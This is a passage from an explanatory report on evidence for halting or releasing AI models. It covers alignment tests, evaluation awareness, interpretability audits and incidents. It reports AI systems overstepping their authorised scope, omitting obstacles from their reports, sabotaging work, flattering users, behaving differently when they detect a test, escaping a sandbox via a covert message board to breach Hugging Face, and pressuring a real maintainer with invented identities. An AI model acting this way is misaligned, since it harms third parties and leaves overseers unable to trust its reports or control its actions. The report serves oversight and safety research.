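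Both results can be correct, because OpenAI's test covers two planted services while AISI's gives the model a whole simulated internet. Staying within scope probably isn't a single trait that one test can measure, so a claim based on either test should be about as narrow as the test. OpenAI accepts this in the system card, warning that a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, but "most aligned model" is a much broader claim.

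The institute also ran an older set of tests on Astra, in which the model helps with AI safety research at a simulated AI company. Astra didn't sabotage the research in any run and very rarely refused to help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods for this kind of testing.

OpenAI released Astra with AISI's findings in the system card. The filters that AISI had switched off would be on for customers, and OpenAI added monitoring of the model's tool use. These safeguards are a reasonable argument for releasing the product, but the argument depends on them working, and the 12% result is still evidence about the underlying model.

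### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). People expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

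*OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) quotes at length from a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining the decision. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. Jain said it was worse at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what it had done. It had improved on "laziness", which here means giving up when a task becomes difficult.

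Jain described a trade-off between reducing laziness and keeping a model within scope. This makes sense because a model that learns to push through obstacles will also push through some that are there for a reason, such as a permission check.

The two problems are worse together than either is alone. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in 1 of 1,000 tasks and fails to report a tenth of those violations. Users then face a hidden violation in 1 of 10,000 tasks. If both rates double, hidden violations become four times as common. These probably do the most damage, because users can often undo an action they know about.

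Jain's statement included no failure rates, numbers of trials or examples, and Jain didn't explain what standard the model had to meet. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined what it meant by scope and authorisation. In late October OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes tests of whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. Good results for Terra wouldn't show how badly GPT-6.1 Astra had done.

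This lack of detail matters less for a voluntary halt than it would for a release. OpenAI itself bore much of the loss from its decision, and its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. With C that low, fairly weak evidence was enough. But outsiders can't use the case as a precedent, because they don't know how large a regression led to the cancellation.

Barez welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices wouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Baronchelli pointed out that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict.

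The press coverage shows why Summerfield and colleagues worry about language. "Lied" and "cheated" suggest intent, which OpenAI's statement didn't establish. "Didn't quite meet the bar" is too vague, since it could describe anything from a slightly overconfident summary to an agent hiding a serious breach.

### Why GPT-6.2 went ahead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they were easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested.

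An agent leaves out a known obstacle if, for example, it reports a data transfer as complete without mentioning that it couldn't open two of the files. This is inaccurate reporting, one of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

A rule against any regression would therefore have stopped both models. A looser rule, that a new model must be about as well aligned overall as the one it replaces, fits both decisions. GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at staying within scope and at reporting, while GPT-6.2 got worse mainly at reporting and held steady on most other tests. A fixed minimum standard could also fit, if GPT-6.2's reports were worse than GPT-6 Astra's but still good enough. Or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard after two months without a new flagship. The published evidence can't show which explanation is right, because it includes no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra.

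The benefits of release don't explain the difference either. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But OpenAI had also expected large gains from GPT-6.1 Astra, and in both cases customers could have kept using GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's own account rests on the trade-off Jain described and on what she called an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. At the time of the cancellation, the company also said it would soon have other models that met this bar. On this account, the balance was wrong in GPT-6.1 Astra and acceptable in GPT-6.2. The day after the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described an approach that combines alignment with sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A company that relies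 on several layers can accept a small decline in one of them. But in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had called the model's own alignment the main way to avoid harm and said there was no substitute for it.

Comparing each model with the last one has two weaknesses. Small declines add up, so if each release were allowed to be 10% more likely than the one before to leave out an obstacle, the rate would more than double after eight releases. The starting point may also be poor. GPT-6.2 matched GPT-6 Astra, which attacked outside targets in 12% of AISI's runs. Mowshowitz also thinks similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because alignment tests become more misleading as models improve and models face harder situations.

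OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing all three models' results on the same tests and the scores that would have led it to hold back GPT-6.2.

### When a model recognises the test

Good results on behavioural tests are weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being tested. Testers call this evaluation awareness and usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for signs such as a remark that the situation looks artificial.

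In one of the six scenarios Apollo used to test GPT-6 Astra, the model labels data for research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do.

Apollo concluded that the low rates, which look like a roughly 200-fold improvement, weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given the short testing period and Astra's awareness of being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's scenarios at the second-highest effort setting, and in 50.6% at the highest.

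The trend over time is less clear. The news site Forkast gives Apollo's earlier figures as 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Astra card gives 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Such a large gap for one model suggests that the rate depends heavily on the version, settings and scenarios, so a change of a few points between models probably means little. Realistic tasks reduce test awareness considerably. When OpenAI had Astra redo real coding tasks from inside the company, 9.6% of runs showed awareness of a test, though this was still well above the 0.76% in the original work.

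These figures cover only what models write down. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and then behave as it would have anyway. OpenAI tries to separate noticing a test from acting on it by having another model judge whether thoughts about the grader came before the good behaviour and seem to explain it. It concedes that this doesn't prove cause. Apollo and OpenAI came closer to proof in a 2025 paper by varying how aware models were of being tested, and found that awareness reduced covert rule-breaking. Researchers can also suppress awareness directly by altering a model's internal activations.

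Awareness weakens good results much more than bad ones, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a dangerous model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, that a safe one does so in 1 of 100,000, and that a tester carries out 200 runs. Now add a 50% chance that the dangerous model recognises the whole set as a test and behaves well throughout. The odds that the model is dangerous change as follows:

| Result of 200 runs | If the model never recognises the test | If it may recognise the test |
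|---|---|---|
| No misbehaviour | Fall about 28,000-fold | Fall 2-fold |
| At least one case | Rise about 500-fold | Rise about 250-fold |

The bad result is still strong evidence, because a safe model would hardly ever produce it, but the clean result loses nearly all its value because half of the dangerous models would now pass. A developer that wants to rely on good behaviour in tests therefore has to show that the model couldn't tell the tests from real work, or that it behaves the same way when it can.

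However, a model might misbehave *because* it thinks the situation is fake, much as a player will rob a bank in a video game. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that AISI's scenario was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the scenario is simulated, the 12% rate is much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one.

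AISI has a good reason not to dismiss the result on those grounds. In earlier incidents, models from other developers acted outside their scope in real environments after writing that parts of those environments were simulated. Suppose a model attacks in a quarter of the runs it believes are fake, never attacks otherwise, and mistakes real work for a simulation 1% of the time. It would attack in 1 of every 400 real tasks of this kind. AISI is now running further experiments to find out how much Astra's belief that a scenario is simulated affects what it does.

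## Evidence from inside the model

Testers who read only a model's written reasoning may miss what shaped its behaviour, so interpretability researchers study its internal computations. Their methods have already changed how much weight some pre-release test results should carry, but two competent researchers can reach contradictory conclusions about the same model.

### From correlation to cause

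As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Most interpretability evidence comes from finding patterns in these numbers or changing them. The table draws on *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which lists a common mistake for each of the main methods.

| Method | What researchers do | Common mistake | Check |
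|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a small program to detect something in the activations, such as whether a statement is false | Assuming that the model uses whatever the probe detects | Change the activations and see whether behaviour changes |
| Features | Split the activations into many simpler patterns and label each one | Assuming that a feature is active whenever its concept is present | Count the cases it misses |
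| Circuit | Look for the parts of the model that together produce a behaviour, often by swapping in activations from another prompt | Relying on one kind of replacement prompt | Repeat with several kinds |
| Steering | Push the activations in a chosen direction and watch what the model does | Assuming that the effect will be the same on unfamiliar inputs | Test on varied tasks |

Suppose a probe for deception gives a high reading whenever the model in the deleted-files case reports its job as done. The probe may have learned to detect deception, or only mentions of missing files, which appear in the same runs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a model.

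Researchers have to intervene to test whether the pattern that the probe detects causes the false report or only correlates with it. They could weaken the pattern and rerun the task. If the model then reports the deletion, and an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the pattern probably contributes to the false report.

Internal evidence could help show why a model acted as it did, which behavioural tests handle badly. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent such actions. But an internal pattern for "forbidden" might be active only because the prompt contains a prohibition, so the conclusion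 is much stronger if changing the pattern also changes what the model does.

### Planting a problem and looking for it

Researchers can measure how well a method finds hidden problems only if they already know what the problems are. In 2025 Anthropic therefore trained a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a re-creation of the model, released so that others could test their own auditing methods on it.

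AISI used a similar design to study how well ten methods detect models that underperform on purpose. One of its teams built the models.

A later Anthropic exercise came closer to a real release decision. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to read the results, and identified all five correctly. The researcher put the chance that the saboteurs were working against Anthropic at over 97% and wrote that they "would try hard to block broad deployment."

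Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three. It had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but those transcripts were lost in averages over thousands of others. A developer that looks only at average scores, whether from behaviour or from internal patterns, could miss a problem its own tests have recorded.

This audit used no interpretability, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage. Evidence from inside a model is most valuable when the model conceals its behaviour, as the 2025 model did, because that is when reading transcripts is least likely to work. But success with planted problems doesn't show how well an audit would work on a real model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls this the challenge of validation, since auditors can't easily tell whether they caught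 everything.

### Suppressing awareness of the test

The best example of interpretability bearing on a release is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in several tests of misbehaviour, but its outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. Anthropic wanted to know how it would behave without this evaluation awareness.

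The researchers first looked for directions in the model's activations that represent being in a test. To find one, they gave the model the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. During a test, they then replaced the model's activations h with h − αv, where v is the resulting direction and α sets how much of it is subtracted. They also used features that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content.

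| Test | Mentioned a test normally | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with awareness suppressed | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

If a model misbehaves in none of 100 scenarios, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. A rate of 8 or 9% is well above that, but it is the highest Anthropic got from several directions, most of which gave between 0 and 5%. Pushing the model in ten random directions produced no misbehaviour, so the effect didn't come from just any disturbance.

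Other explanations remain. In one scenario the model normally refused to delete incriminating files, but with its awareness of being tested suppressed, it deleted them without discussing whether it should. The intervention may have removed its suspicion of a test, or it may have damaged its reasoning. Anthropic also adjusted the strength of the intervention by hand, and couldn't rule out that some directions represented good behaviour as well as awareness of a test.

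Even so, the experiment could have changed a decision. If Anthropic had set a limit of 5% in advance, the model would have passed the ordinary test and failed the modified one. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same treatment and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. The final version never misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, which Anthropic took as a sign that it had improved and hadn't only become better at spotting tests.

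Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and on later models, with mostly modest effects:

- **Claude Opus 4.6.** Suppression made the model somewhat more willing to go along with misuse and harmful system prompts. Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, notes that it reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had much less effect on unspoken awareness.
- **Claude Mythos Preview.** Cooperation with misuse rose again, but deception and power-seeking hardly changed, according to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without any suppression.
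- **Claude Opus 4.7.** The effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in earlier models, though still modest.

If Opus 4.6 still recognises the test under suppression, its good behaviour there isn't evidence of how it acts when it believes a situation is real. Anthropic also suggested that noticing something artificial might be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppression would remove caution that the model also applies in real use, and the modified test would overstate the danger.

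Evaluation awareness is a growing problem. By June 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour were still modest. In November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal evidence linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

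cheema's complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed. The complaint seems fair, because a model that becomes slightly more polite during tests is very different from one that stops cheating. A small outside experiment suggests that the effect may no longer be modest. In one coding environment that tempts models to cheat, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment, but a developer could run the same comparison across a whole audit.

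### How much depends on the analyst

The strongest evidence against relying on interpretability alone comes from research on circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) asks whether two competent analysts would report compatible findings if they studied the same model with the same tool but chose different defensible settings. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documents explaining how their systems work. An explanation from interpretability would be worth little in such a file if a second analyst would have submitted an incompatible one.

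Mahale used GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, and a standard task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. An analyst looking for the circuit behind this ability has to make seven choices:

- the method for scoring how much each connection matters
- the way to disable a connection
- the altered text that supplies replacement activations
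- the measure of how well a circuit performs
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main analysis. The options could be combined in 15,840 ways, called specifications, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. A simple program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers performed the computation and whether it involved few or many components.

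The most common conclusion, found in 41.1% of these analyses, was that many components in the early layers were responsible. The second most common, found in 28.5%, was that a few components in the late layers were responsible, which contradicts the first. The chance that two randomly chosen analyses have different conclusions is 73.2%, calculated as one minus the sum of the squared shares of each conclusion. With nine different conclusions, the maximum possible is about 89%.

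Standardising the performance measure, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the method does find something real.

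Mahale proposes a test of whether such evidence is fit to file. The analyst lists every defensible setting, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and reports what share of the analyses support the most common statement. With a tolerance of 20%, that share must be at least 80%. In this study it was only 41.1%, and even the simplest version of the statement, with two possible answers, reached 72.9%.

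The test is useful because a regulator can apply it without deciding which settings are correct. But it only measures whether different analyses give the same answer, and that answer can be wrong. A developer could also pass by listing only settings that favour its conclusion, so somebody else should approve the list.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale says it is unclear whether disagreement would be higher or lower in larger models. Mahale plans to repeat the study on a second small model. The analyses that survived were also unevenly spread across measures of performance, since one measure lost 0.3% of its analyses and another lost 78%. The result is about circuits, so it doesn't show that steering experiments are equally unstable, although they involve similar choices. An analyst who reported only one direction from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment could have given almost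 any figure from 0 to 9%.

### Rules for auditing interpretability

Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods made direct comparison impossible.

One proposal is a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that don't fit into papers, and revise them at any time. Experts would turn the practices that work into guidelines for auditors. The system would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that an auditor could see which claims lose support if one of them proves wrong.

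Some minimum requirements are already clear enough to use:

- run the method on a random or scrambled model, where it should find nothing
- test the explanation on new kinds of input
- report the cases where it fails
- intervene to check that the supposed cause matters

Lan and colleagues don't want these four requirements to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct, and they think nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers have tried it in practice. That is sensible for science, but a developer with a suspicious internal finding can't wait for the field to mature. The developer can at least meet the four requirements, most of which take days rather than years, and publish how the result varies with the settings of the analysis. This would also give outsiders something close to the error rate and standards that American judges look for under *Daubert*.

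### A warning sign and a clean scan

In some cases, an internal sign of deception can justify holding a deployment even though the absence of such a sign can't justify a release.

Suppose 1 in 100 new models has a hidden tendency to deceive. A detector flags 80% of those models (its hit rate) and 5% of the others (its false-alarm rate). Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 others. A flagged model therefore has an 80 in 575 chance of being deceptive, or about 14%. Among the 9,425 models it doesn't flag, 20 are deceptive, or about 0.2%.

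In the earlier cost example, a one-month hold was justified at about a 1% chance of danger, and permanent withdrawal at 20%. By those figures, one flag justifies a hold but not withdrawal. If a second method with the same rates also flagged the model, and its errors were independent of the first method's, the probability of danger would rise to 72%, which is enough to justify withdrawal.

So far the clean result looks useful too, since 0.2% is well below 1%. The difficulty is that nobody knows the hit rate for real deceptive models. Researchers measure it on models with planted problems, and a tendency that arose naturally might look different inside. Suppose the real hit rate is only 20%:

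| Hit rate | Chance of deception after a flag | Chance of deception after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.8% |

The flag would still justify a hold. The clean scan would barely have moved the probability from its starting point of 1%.

The asymmetry therefore depends on knowing the false-alarm rate better than the hit rate. That is usually realistic because there are many more ordinary models to test than confirmed deceptive ones, though some of the "ordinary" models might have undetected problems. If the weaker detector's false-alarm rate were also 20%, a flag from it would be no evidence of deception. A developer that has never run its detector on ordinary models shouldn't halt a release because of one alarming reading, except perhaps for the few days needed to find out how common such readings are.

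Small trials give only rough estimates of an audit's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Treutlein and colleagues' audit caught all three saboteurs, but at the usual 95% confidence level, its true hit rate could still be as low as 37%. It also cleared both harmless models, but its false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

If internal evidence could count only against a release, a developer could avoid bad findings by never looking inside its models. It would also have less reason to build better detectors. A fairer rule would require a scan before release and weigh a clean result by how well the detector has performed on models trained to hide what it looks for. At present, a clean result probably deserves some weight, but not enough to replace other evidence.

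### A model's account of its own reasons

Asking the model would be much easier. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, the philosopher Kristina Šekrst (2026) argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence of what it reports only if the statement is really about the model that produces it and the state it describes helped cause the statement.

Šekrst traced where AI statements about being conscious come from in two families of small models whose training data is public. Denials of consciousness by an AI were almost absent from the huge collection of text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example conversations that developers chose later. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, the models mostly stopped describing themselves in the way they had learned. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained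 claim to be conscious.

The study is about consciousness, and its largest model has 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. But the causal condition also applies to a model's reasons for acting. For example, a developer that trains a model to say it has no hidden goals learns very little when the model says so.

A model's confession isn't automatically reliable either. Anthropic trained one of its saboteur models partly on documents that described the model's sabotage. In one transcript, the model wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, reasoned that refusing a forbidden request might build trust, and then refused. The goal was real because Anthropic had trained it into the model, but the model's statement of that goal might have come from the documents, whether or not the goal influenced the refusal.

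Written reasoning has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In interviews, the model's responses often included the caveat that its positive answers about its situation might result only from its training.

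Testers should treat a model's account of its reasons as a lead to check. If the account is that the model deleted files to save time, testers can rerun the task with no deadline. If the deletions continue at the same rate, the explanation was probably wrong. If they seem to stop, testers need enough runs to rule out chance, which means about 600 runs without a deletion for a behavior that normally occurs once in 200. If the account instead includes a second folder that the model deleted without telling anyone, testers can check whether that folder is missing. If it is, that is evidence regardless of what caused the model to mention it.

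## Incidents and records of use

A real incident, such as a second folder missing from a customer's computer, can't be dismissed as an artificial test. It shows that harm is possible in practice, despite whatever safeguards were in place. It is weaker evidence in other ways. It usually has no control, such as the same task given to another model or with clearer instructions. The failure rate is often unknown, because nobody has counted the similar tasks that went well. The cause can also stay in dispute for months, while the decision about a halt has to be made in hours or days.

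### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a user who had stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI published an account of the decision on May 2. The update had done well on automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and hadn't identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no test for flattery. It released the update based on the test results and later called this the wrong decision.

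The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the model's flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. If a flattering model is at least as likely as a good one to please users in a short trial, a favourable result is no evidence against flattery. The testers' unease was vague, but a bad update was probably more likely than a good one to cause it, so on this point it deserved more weight than the favourable test results.

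For two days after the launch, OpenAI monitored how people used the model. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, April 28. Nobody had measured how often the model gave harmful replies or shown that the update had injured anyone. But user complaints were enough to justify the rollback because the previous version was available and familiar, so returning to it caused little disruption.

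OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability on the basis of qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. Testers' impressions can therefore count as evidence, but how much weight they should get remains unsettled. A blind comparison would help. If 20 testers compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and 16 prefer the old one, the probability that at least 16 would prefer it by chance alone is less than 1%.

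### The suspension of Cruise's driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted after a single crash. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if there is an unreasonable risk to public safety. This standard doesn't require a crash rate or proof that another crash is likely. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, on the grounds that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It still allowed Cruise to test cars with a human safety driver.

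According to the DMV, the video that Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise said it had shown them everything. The company later hired a law firm, which concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it. The firm also concluded that staff who knew about the dragging hadn't mentioned it. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal investigators.

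One crash was fairly weak evidence of how often such crashes would happen. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles, and the company later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur every 10 to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 5 million miles would have a 39% chance of at least one such crash at the higher rate and a 5% chance at the lower rate.

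The missing footage mattered more because the DMV depended on Cruise for most of its information. A regulator that learns of one omission has reason to doubt the company's other reports, including the reassuring ones. Treating the omission as a separate ground for suspension also means a company can't improve its position by hiding a bad log. An AI developer that gives an outside tester incomplete logs should expect the same treatment.

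### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym got out of their isolated environment. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for solutions to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part.

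OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it make it possible to compare what staff knew at each stage with what they halted:

| Date | What staff knew | What they halted |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing reported |
| June 27 | A security alert led to a test run in which agents used a message board to get around the network's limits | Nothing; on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
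| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator access to an internal software service | The service, and hacking tests until July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Agents had broken into OpenAI's systems again, and credentials they held matched those stolen from Hugging Face | ExploitGym |
| July 23–25 | Investigators had identified the research model as the main cause | All use and training of that model and its derivatives |

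The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, so the decision on June 27 was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion. By then, staff had confirmed that agents were doing something nobody had authorised. They didn't know how serious it was, but pausing a test run for a few days is a small burden, and by the cost formula even a small chance of an intrusion would have justified it. The people who led the response on July 5 also didn't know about the message board or its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

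The intrusion was also one of the reasons OpenAI later halted work well beyond the test, pausing training for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold.

OpenAI's investigation also found a likely cause. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents kept looking for a way to finish tasks that may have been impossible. They were also working without the instructions and controls that customers' versions have. In a later OpenAI test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software reduced attacks on infrastructure, and the largest reduction was more than 100-fold.

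That result is a reasonable argument for halting the test and the research model but leaving Sol on the market. OpenAI's claim about monitoring is weaker. It found that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. But it had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the next incident would be a better test of the monitor.

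### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

A week later, AISI had its own incident during a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters.

On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. Staff had very little evidence of how common the behaviour was, but the agent might still have been acting against real people, and AISI could restart the tests later.

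The full review found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 and 1 of Sol's 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Nine of 43 runs is 21%. If the runs had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 36%. The uncertainty is greater than that because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look unsolvable by legitimate means, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

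The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no filters. AISI also had some warning, having found earlier that month that five frontier models tried to cheat on its hacking tests in 8% to 14% of cases, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts. Willison's point is a good argument against running such tests with open internet access, but it doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had understood that its targets were real.

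### Replaying the attack

AISI's researchers tried to answer that question by rerunning the incident. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a written summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) generated such a summary from just before the model submitted the code and edited it in up to 16 places. The edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued the task while another program simulated everything the model could reach. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether the attack would do harm and whether it was allowed.

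After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

With so few runs, the true rate under the ban could be from about 3% to 31%. The ban was also in the summary, whereas a customer would normally put such a rule in the main instructions. Even so, the replays are strong evidence against the most innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its target was simulated. If that were true, evidence that the target was real should have stopped it. The model also tended to find bad reasons for believing in a simulation. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer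 was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

Each replay starts just before the attack, so it measures how likely the model is to carry out the attack from that point, not how often it would reach that point in ordinary work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same nine runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company found severe overreach and dishonesty. On July 30, Anthropic had judged three other incidents less harshly. In those incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. It later decided that it had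 relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

Anthropic changed its mind partly because of replays, which separated three cases that had looked similar:

- Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence that its surroundings were real became stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
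- An internal research model had stopped by itself during the incident, but in most reruns it carried on.

Without replays, the research model would have looked like the safest of the three. Clearer rules about authorisation are a plausible remedy for Opus 4.7 but are less likely to be enough for Mythos 5.

### Did newer models improve?

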